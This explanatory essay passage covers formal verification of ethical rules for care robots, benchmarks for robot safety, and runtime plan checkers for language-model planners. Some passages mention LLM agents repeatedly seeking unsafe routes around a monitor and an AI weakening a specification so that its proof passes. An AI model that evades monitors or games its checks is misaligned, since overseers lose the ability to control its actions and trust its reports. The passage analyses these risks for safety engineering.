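The check applies to the design, not to the physical robot. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) describes the last step of the method as verifying "software design models". Engineers can generate code automatically from a verified RoboChart model, which reduces the risk that the program differs from the design. But the proof starts from the event *HumanOnFloor*, so it doesn't cover a fall behind the kitchen table that the camera doesn't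 see. Calinescu and colleagues show how the tool rejects a bad design, but they don't report a completed verification of the ALMI robot.

### Nine sets of rules

The best evidence that the checks find real problems is Feng and colleagues' study of 233 rules for nine systems, including a dressing robot, a drone that detects tree diseases, a system that monitors drivers' attention, and ALMI. Eight stakeholders wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They reviewed the rules by hand, then met the developers of LEGOS-SLEEC to go through its findings.

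| Fault | Confirmed by stakeholders | Rejected as false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in particular situations | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |
| Total | 68 | 6 |

The abstract gives the total as 62, but a table of repairs adds up to 63 and the detailed results to 68. Each set of rules took less than a minute to check on a laptop.

More than half of the confirmed faults were gaps, in which the rules failed to prevent something the stakeholders had said they were worried about. Most repairs therefore added a rule (60%) or refined one (23%). Each conflict depended on only two or three out of dozens of conditions, which is probably why people had missed them. The stakeholders estimated that using the tool instead of their manual review would have saved them at least ten hours.

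The study has no control group, and its authors included the stakeholders and the developers, although they worked in separate teams. It shows that the tool finds faults that careful people overlook, but it does not show how much better the rules are for users.

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the pairwise method on the firefighting drone and the dressing robot, using rules from five experts and some of their own. They found 8 conflicts and 22 redundancies in the drone's 17 rules, and 3 conflicts and 6 redundancies in the dressing robot's 21. All the dressing robot's conflicts arose because experts had used different names for the same thing. They then checked each design against the rules that applied to it. The drone broke one of the two that applied, and the dressing robot broke one of five.

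This method is much slower. Checking the dressing robot's 21 rules took up to 38 minutes on a large server. When the researchers made every deadline eight times longer, the search for redundancies did not finish within six hours. The model checker has to step through every unit of time, and the measures can change at each step. The slowness could be a problem for rules that combine seconds with days, such as a rule about how long a user's consent remains valid.

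### Why agreement on the rules is not enough

Dennis and Fisher argue that stakeholders can approve a set of rules that is still wrong, and give the example of a smart home that would not evacuate. Its designers had written the model themselves and thought it was straightforward. Dennis and Fisher expect that many people would have missed the problem even with the model translated into ordinary language.

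ALMI's published rules support their argument. According to the Normative Requirements Repository, the four people who wrote the rules had backgrounds in computer science, engineering, moral psychology and law. Their original fall rule already forbade a call without assent, and the robot had no way to recognise an unresponsive person. Yet Feng and colleagues' check found no over-restrictiveness in ALMI. One listed purpose was that the robot could call emergency services while somebody was on the floor, and the rules met it because a conscious person could agree to the call. Nobody had listed helping someone who couldn't answer as a purpose, so the tool didn't check whether the rules allowed it.

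The tool found a conflict involving the fall rule, but the stakeholders resolved it partly by removing the robot's duty to call for help, which made the rules less protective. The Normative Requirements Repository records that they replaced the fall rule with three others. When somebody falls, the robot must ask whether to call for help. If the person doesn't assent, it must not call emergency services or tell the caregiver. None of the published rules requires the robot to call if the person says yes.

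A rule for the dressing robot has a similar problem. It requires the robot to call support within a minute of a fall, unless the user doesn't assent, "unless emergency". Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the user's assent matters only if there is no emergency. But the last exception overrides the earlier one and doesn't specify what the robot must do instead, so the robot has no duty to call in an emergency. The robot's design passed the check against this rule. The rule should end by requiring a call in an emergency, which is what the experts meant.

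Stage 5 checks whether the program follows its rules. Dennis and Fisher also want designers to test the rules themselves on particular scenarios, and a useful one here would be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\mathit{fall} \land \neg\mathit{responsive}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 4\,\mathrm{min}}\,\mathit{call}\big)$$

which means that whenever somebody falls and doesn't respond, the robot calls for help within four minutes. ALMI's original rule fails this test, and so do its three replacements and the guardrail as described. The repaired rule from 2026 passes.

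LEGOS-SLEEC can already check scenarios like this one if stakeholders enter the opposite outcome as a concern. The two approaches are therefore compatible, and the main difficulty is thinking of the right scenarios. Nurses who treat people after falls would probably have thought of an unconscious person immediately. Calinescu and colleagues propose shared collections of requirements for each type of application. If a standard for care robots included such a collection, with scenarios as well as rules, manufacturers would not each have to think of the case where a person can't answer.

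More thorough consultation would help too, but Dennis and Fisher point out that it isn't always possible. A robot may learn its user's values over time, after everyone has approved the original rules. They suggest such a robot could check its new rules against standard scenarios while it runs, and report any preference that seems contrary to ordinary ethics.

### When stakeholders disagree

Stakeholders may also disagree about rules they fully understand. Suppose a resident wants the robot to respect her refusal for four minutes after a fall, while her daughter wants it to call for help immediately. A checking tool can show that these wishes conflict, but not which should prevail.

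Calinescu and colleagues say that if disagreement prevents the team from completing a stage, the team should cancel the project. They consider this a positive outcome because it keeps a robot that could violate people's norms out of use. It is useful to remember that a manufacturer can decide not to build something, but cancelling a project can also harm people. Without the robot, the resident might lie on the kitchen floor until her carer arrives the next morning, which neither she nor her daughter wants. Letting any stakeholder stop a project would also give the most stubborn person the most power. Standards bodies avoid this by not requiring unanimity.

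Some disagreements can be settled without everyone accepting the same rule. The rule language allows constants, which the team can set when it installs the robot, for example to reflect a user's preferences. One constant could be how long the robot respects a refusal, and the tools would help find the acceptable range. Any value under two minutes avoids a conflict with a later smoke alarm, so the resident could choose 90 seconds but not four minutes, unless the designers also changed the smoke-alarm rule.

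This works for numbers, but not for a dispute about whether a camera belongs in the kitchen at all. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) study how people and autonomous agents can resolve conflicts between norms together. Calinescu and colleagues cite this work as a way to identify exceptions systematically, and also call for better methods of deliberation and formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. Until such methods exist, a manufacturer could at least publish the objections it rejected and its reasons, so a family choosing a robot can see whether someone has already raised their concern.

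## Robots controlled by language models

The rules for the ALMI cooking robot refer to events its designers listed in advance, such as a person on the floor. A robot that gets its plans from a language model can also respond to things nobody listed, such as a soft toy on a hot stove. Engineers can instruct such a robot in ordinary English, but they can't examine all its possible decisions as they did with the earlier robots. They can instead test how well the model judges situations, or check each plan before the robot carries it out.

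### A planner with no list of plans

Google's Gemini Robotics models, released in July 2026, divide the work between two neural networks. A planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, watches video, talks to people and breaks a request into steps. It hands each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and words into motor commands. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that developers can declare the action model as a tool for the planner to call, as it might call a search engine. General-purpose language models are also getting better at controlling robots. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) offer open-source software for testing them, which they have used on six controllers based on frontier models.

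A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has explicit beliefs and a finite list of plans, so a model checker can try every combination. There were 65,536 for the rescue robot's consequence engine. A neural network has no such list and calculates its plan from all the pixels and words it receives. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. Engineers can't sort these pictures into a few cases, because they don't know which differences will change the plan. A language model may also produce different plans for the same request, because it usually chooses its words partly at random.

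*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between the two designs as a compromise. Symbolic programs such as BDI agents are often easier to understand and verify, while learned systems usually cope better with large and varied problems. The problems in a care home are varied, so manufacturers have a good reason to accept a planner that is harder to verify.

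### Constitutions for robots

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't program Asimov's laws because the laws were in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, point out that language models have removed this obstacle. Their team at Google DeepMind starts the model's instructions with a list of written rules, a "constitution", and asks the model whether a proposed action would break any of them.

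The team generates the rules from pictures:

1. It takes a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing an everyday task.
2. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it.
3. The vision-language model invents several situations for the new picture, each with good, neutral and bad instructions.
4. It writes rules that would prevent the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw produced "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

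The same instruction can be right in one situation and wrong in another. A demolition robot may well need to pick up a chainsaw, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table should leave it alone.

This process yields thousands of overlapping rules. A step called auto-merge keeps a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and adding it creates no ethical conflict. In another step, auto-amending, a language model repeatedly invents a case in which a rule gives a bad result and revises the rule, until it finds no more such cases. Asimov's first law, for instance, could stop a robot surgeon from operating, because cutting a patient is an injury. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

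Sermanet and colleagues measured how often the model's verdict on an instruction matched people's. Auto-amending one generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than Asimov's laws or no constitution.

Auto-merge doesn't remove every conflict. One of the published constitutions has a rule to "obtain consent before performing any actions" and another to call for help without hesitation when a situation becomes unsafe. If a resident has fainted, the robot can't follow both. Most language models would probably call for help, which is right, but because of their general training. The constitution doesn't rank the two rules, so an auditor who read it couldn't tell what the robot would do.

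Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend any constitution for general use, because laws and customs differ. They want people to review and edit the rules, and say that the published ones are for research only. They also describe, but have not built, a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reaches the robot's body, much as the NAO's ethical layer does. The main advantage of a constitution over a set of formulas is that residents and their families can read it and object, but nobody can prove that the model will apply it correctly.

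### What the ASIMOV tests measure

The same project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of questions about physical safety. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe the second version and the results of the leading models of September 2025:

| Part | Material | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports | The three best models named the likeliest injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top score for judging how severe an injury could be after a proposed action was 66%. |
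| Video | 287 generated clips | Every family of models recognised risks less well than in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the last moment to intervene, to within half a second, in 56% of clips. |
| Constraints | 164 pictures, each with a limit on what the robot can do | Models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. |

A typical limit is that the robot needs both arms for anything over 10 kg and can't lift more than 20 kg. The model has to estimate the weights from a picture.

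Scores have risen quickly since then. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports Google's figures for two later tests. ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions and 93.0% on detecting people within a metre. The version released in April scored 47.2% and 51.1%, below general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 95.9% and 77.1%.

Even with a score of 93%, a robot that passed residents 50 times a day would misjudge three or four of those encounters if it made mistakes at the same rate as in the test. An earlier Google DeepMind page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, warns that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for ER 2, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare, so a manufacturer that used it to deliver medicines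 in a care home would probably break Google's terms.

Newer tests examine how a robot responds to a risk as well as whether it notices one. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts that a task is impossible, and asks for human help when unsure. Google's launch posts give no scores for it. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that choosing between accepting and refusing is too crude, and includes the decision whether to recover alone or let a human take over.

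None of these tests amounts to certification. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but not the whole system, and doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. For example, no general benchmark can determine whether a robot may enter the medicine room in a particular care home.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

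Engineers can't check every possible plan in advance, but they can check each plan after a language model produces it. Given a plan as a sequence of actions $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and a rule as a temporal logic formula $\varphi$, a checker determines whether the plan satisfies the rule, written $\pi \models \varphi$.

Suppose the care-home delivery robot had a language-model planner, and the planner proposed this:

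1. Pick up the parcel.
2. Drive to room 12.
3. Enter.
4. Put the parcel on the table.

The rule is still that the robot must not enter an occupied room without permission. If the sensor reads "occupied" and nobody has given permission, the checker rejects step 3 and returns the plan to the planner, which might then insert "knock and ask" before that step. Since the resident may say no, the robot has to check again at the door. The checker doesn't need any information about the network that wrote the plan.

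Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. Three of the systems they cover have been tried on household or other physical tasks, simulated or real:

| System | Method | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| VerifyLLM | Uses a language model and temporal logic to check a robot's plan before it starts, a few actions at a time | Detects missing prerequisites, redundant actions and position errors; works best with five actions at a time |
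| AgentSpec | Applies explicit rules to each action while the agent runs, like the SLEEC guardrails | Eliminated all hazardous actions by embodied agents, at a cost of milliseconds per rule |
| ProbGuard | Learns from earlier runs how likely the current one is to end in a violation | Reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65.37%, with 80.4% of tasks completed |

A short window can miss dangers that build up slowly. If a robot turns on the stove in step 2 and leaves the house in step 12, no group of five consecutive actions contains both, so the checker has to keep a record that the stove is on. Rules for single actions have a similar weakness, because turning on a stove and leaving a house are each harmless on their own. ProbGuard avoids some of these misses by predicting violations. In driving tests it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms, but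 it needs records of earlier runs in the same kind of setting.

Blocking an unsafe action also doesn't complete the task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handled customers' transactions, in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept looking for other unsafe routes. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe action will get through. If a monitor had a 94% chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts, at least one would get through about 46% of the time. Robots may behave differently from these agents, but a delivery robot still has to bring the resident's insulin as well as avoid unsafe actions.

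A better monitor would help the planner find a permitted alternative. Agent-C, another system in the review, does this for single actions. It prevents the model from generating a forbidden tool call and has it generate a permitted one instead. With Agent-C, GPT-5 followed the rules in 100% of tests, up from 83.7%, and completed slightly more tasks. The tests covered retail and airline bookings, where permitted alternatives are much easier to list than in a kitchen.

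### Formal Raising

In *Formal Raising*, Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump of the University of Bremen propose using formal rules while a model is learning as well as when it acts. They build on Alan Turing's suggestion that engineers should educate a "child machine" instead of programming an adult mind, and on a recent proposal to teach language models values from the start of training. In their approach, a small program compares possible actions according to explicit ethical properties. These comparisons can serve as training examples, and cases that the properties don't settle go to a human teacher.

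Each property has a priority and may also be a hard rule. In the example list, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, non-manipulation 60, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and keeping commitments 30. Non-discrimination is a hard rule. For each action *a* and property *i*, the program receives a value $v_i(a)$, which is 1 if the action violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. It then compares actions from the highest priority down, as the unmanned aircraft did.

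In the main example, an attacker asks where somebody is:

| Property | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life (100) | Violated | Satisfied |
| Truthfulness (50) | Satisfied | Violated |

The actions already differ at priority 100, so the program chooses the lie. Nobody had to write an exception that permits lying to save a life. The record still shows that the lie violated truthfulness, so an auditor can distinguish a justified lie from an answer that broke no rule. But the program compares only the actions it receives. If refusing to answer would also keep the person safe, it would violate neither property, and the program would choose it over both options, provided that the planner had proposed it.

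The example program puts hard rules before all priorities. It chooses any action that breaks no hard rule over one that does, even if someone dies as a result, because protection of life is not a hard rule. Suppose a care home is on fire and a robot can lead residents out one at a time. One plan starts with wheelchair users, who can't leave by themselves. The other follows room numbers and will probably leave a wheelchair user to die. If the program receives the label "discriminates" for the first plan, it chooses the second. A crude test for unequal treatment might produce that label, though few people would call the plan discriminatory. Designers should therefore use very few hard rules, or make protection of life one of them.

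If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that the ethical model doesn't rank one above the other. The rescue robot on the grid broke such ties by distance to its goal. Drechsler and Plump object that an arbitrary tie-breaker gives a false impression of ethical certainty. They suggest asking a human, adding properties, or openly using a non-ethical criterion. A robot in a burning building has no time to ask a human, so its designers would need to choose the criterion beforehand and publish it.

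### When a lie and the truth get the same label

Like the labels in the aircraft's ranking, a value of 0 or 1 can't express how bad or how likely a violation is. In the example of the attacker, suppose the truth gives him a 90% chance of finding and killing the woman he is looking for. The lie sends him to the wrong address, but he has a 5% chance of finding her anyway. Most people would call a 5% chance of murder a substantial danger to life, so both answers get the label "violated" at priority 100:

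| Property | Truth (90% risk) | Lie (5% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life (100) | 1 | 1 |
| Truthfulness (50) | 0 | 1 |

The answers now rank equally on protection of life, so the program chooses the more truthful one and tells the attacker where she is. In a hundred such cases, about 85 more people would die under this policy than if the program lied.

Counting only risks above 10% would fix this case, but in another case the program would accept a 9% risk of death to avoid telling a harmless lie.

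Robot testers have had the same difficulty with physical force. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that under a limit of 200 newtons, a yes-or-no verdict treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as an impact of 500. The benchmark therefore measures how severe a violation is. Drechsler and Plump mention thresholds, quantitative risk and probabilities as possible extensions. Splitting protection of life into probability bands, as designers could do for the aircraft, would also fix the example.

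### Who decides that a life is in danger

The comparison program is short enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. However, it can't identify lies or dangers itself and relies on another component to label each action. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision can be wrong in practice if the labels are wrong. The proof guarantees only that the program picks the best of the proposed actions, given the labels.

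Some labels are much harder to get right than "occupied". Suppose the 80-year-old woman's home-care robot says, "I'd be so happy if you walked to the kitchen with me." This might be friendly encouragement or manipulation by a machine that has no feelings. The label determines whether the robot may say it, and reasonable people who agreed on all the priorities would still disagree about the label.

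Errors also add up, because comparing two actions on eight properties takes 16 labels. ER 2 scored 97.9% for following safety instructions. If each label were right that often and the errors were independent, all 16 would be right in only 71% of comparisons. Many errors wouldn't change the choice, but one wrong label for protection of life could. The 66% score for severity after an action also suggests that predicting consequences is harder than following instructions, although newer models probably do better.

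The errors may not be independent, because a manufacturer could easily use the same language model to propose the actions and label them. If the model fails to detect a child behind a door, it will propose driving through and then label the action safe. Dantas and colleagues note that a model which generates unsafe plans can also produce justifications for them when it is used to review its own plans. A certifier should ask for measured error rates for each label and, where possible, for labels from a separate source, such as a pressure sensor or a differently trained model.

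### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medicine, to rate the evidence for nine principal claims. They rated it "moderate" for two claims and "very low", the lowest rating, for the other seven, which means that larger studies would probably find substantially different figures for those seven. The evidence that temporal rules can achieve 100% compliance in closed domains was rated "very low" because it comes from two studies of narrow tasks. The evidence about agents that work around a monitor got the same rating because nobody has repeated the experiment.

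The ratings are, if anything, too high. Medical reviewers normally start observational studies at "low", but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "high" because automatic benchmarks resemble controlled studies. They say stricter readers should lower each rating by one level. One person did the review's original screening, and a repeated search in September found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

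The review identifies specification as the main bottleneck. People express safety requirements in ordinary language, but putting them into a formal language takes experts, and there are too few to write rules for every kind of workplace. Language models can translate the requirements, but a translation can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing. In one test of planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were valid but only 24.8% were correct. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old, and current ones may well do much better, but somebody who knows what the rule was meant to achieve still has to check the translation.

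Consider the instruction "give the tablet only after a meal". A translator might write

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{tablet} \rightarrow \mathit{Once}\ \mathit{meal}\big)$$

where *Once* means "at some earlier time". This is a well-formed rule, but after the resident's first recorded meal it permits a tablet at any time for the rest of her life. A model checker would find no violation if the robot gave her one on an empty stomach at midnight. The nurse meant something like $\mathit{Once}_{\le 30\,\mathrm{min}}$.

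Dantas and colleagues call the result of such a check "false assurance". It can be worse than no check, because a family that sees a certificate may stop watching what the robot does. A certificate should therefore state each rule in plain language and list the verdicts for a few cases, such as a tablet ten minutes after lunch and a tablet at midnight, so that a nurse could spot the mistake without reading the formula.

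### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs has traditionally been a large part of the work of verification, and AI is taking over much of it. One approach uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A language model writes the hints the verifier needs, and the verifier accepts the program only if the proof is complete. According to Dantas and colleagues, a 2026 system called DafnyPro completed 86% of the proofs in a standard benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the previous best. AutoRocq works with the proof assistant Rocq, and its developers tested it on 641 theorems from a software verification competition. Users don't have to trust the AI, because the proof checker rejects any faulty step.

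This should make robot software cheaper to verify, especially the small components that decide what a robot may do. For example, an AI could probably write the general proof that the NAO's ethical layer still lacks, and a computer could recheck it in much less than the nine days needed for three tasks. Frequent updates would then be less of an obstacle to certification. Proofs would also be easier to justify for modest robots, such as a parcel carrier, whose makers would never have hired a specialist.

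It is unclear how much time AI would save. DafnyPro's 86% measures completed proofs rather than engineers' hours, and it comes from one study of benchmark programs, so Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest rating. Suppose a manufacturer needs 100 days to verify a robot's decisions: 50 for proofs, 30 for agreeing and writing the rules, and 20 for testing sensors and labels. If AI reduced the proofs to five days, the total would fall to 55. The rules and testing would take up 50 of those days, because they require talking to residents and watching the robot.

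When proofs are easy to produce, people may be tempted to let the AI write the rules too. Suppose it has to program a medicine dispenser and prove that the machine never gives more than the maximum dose. A program that never dispenses anything satisfies this rule, and the proof is easy. The specification also needs a rule that the resident gets her medicine on time, and a proof checker won't detect that this rule is missing. An AI required to deliver a finished proof might even weaken a rule until the program satisfies it.

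Drechsler and Plump suggest a safer division of labour, in which a language model drafts formal properties from policy documents, other tools look for contradictions and redundancies, and human experts approve the result. A standards committee could use the same method on a draft clause, and ask the model for cases where the formula and the English wording give different results. Experts need this help too, as one of the illustrative formulas in *Formal Raising* shows. It is meant to require assistance within two steps of an emergency, but in the usual meaning of its operator it requires assistance at both steps. A robot that called an ambulance at the first step and then went to open the front door would break the rule.
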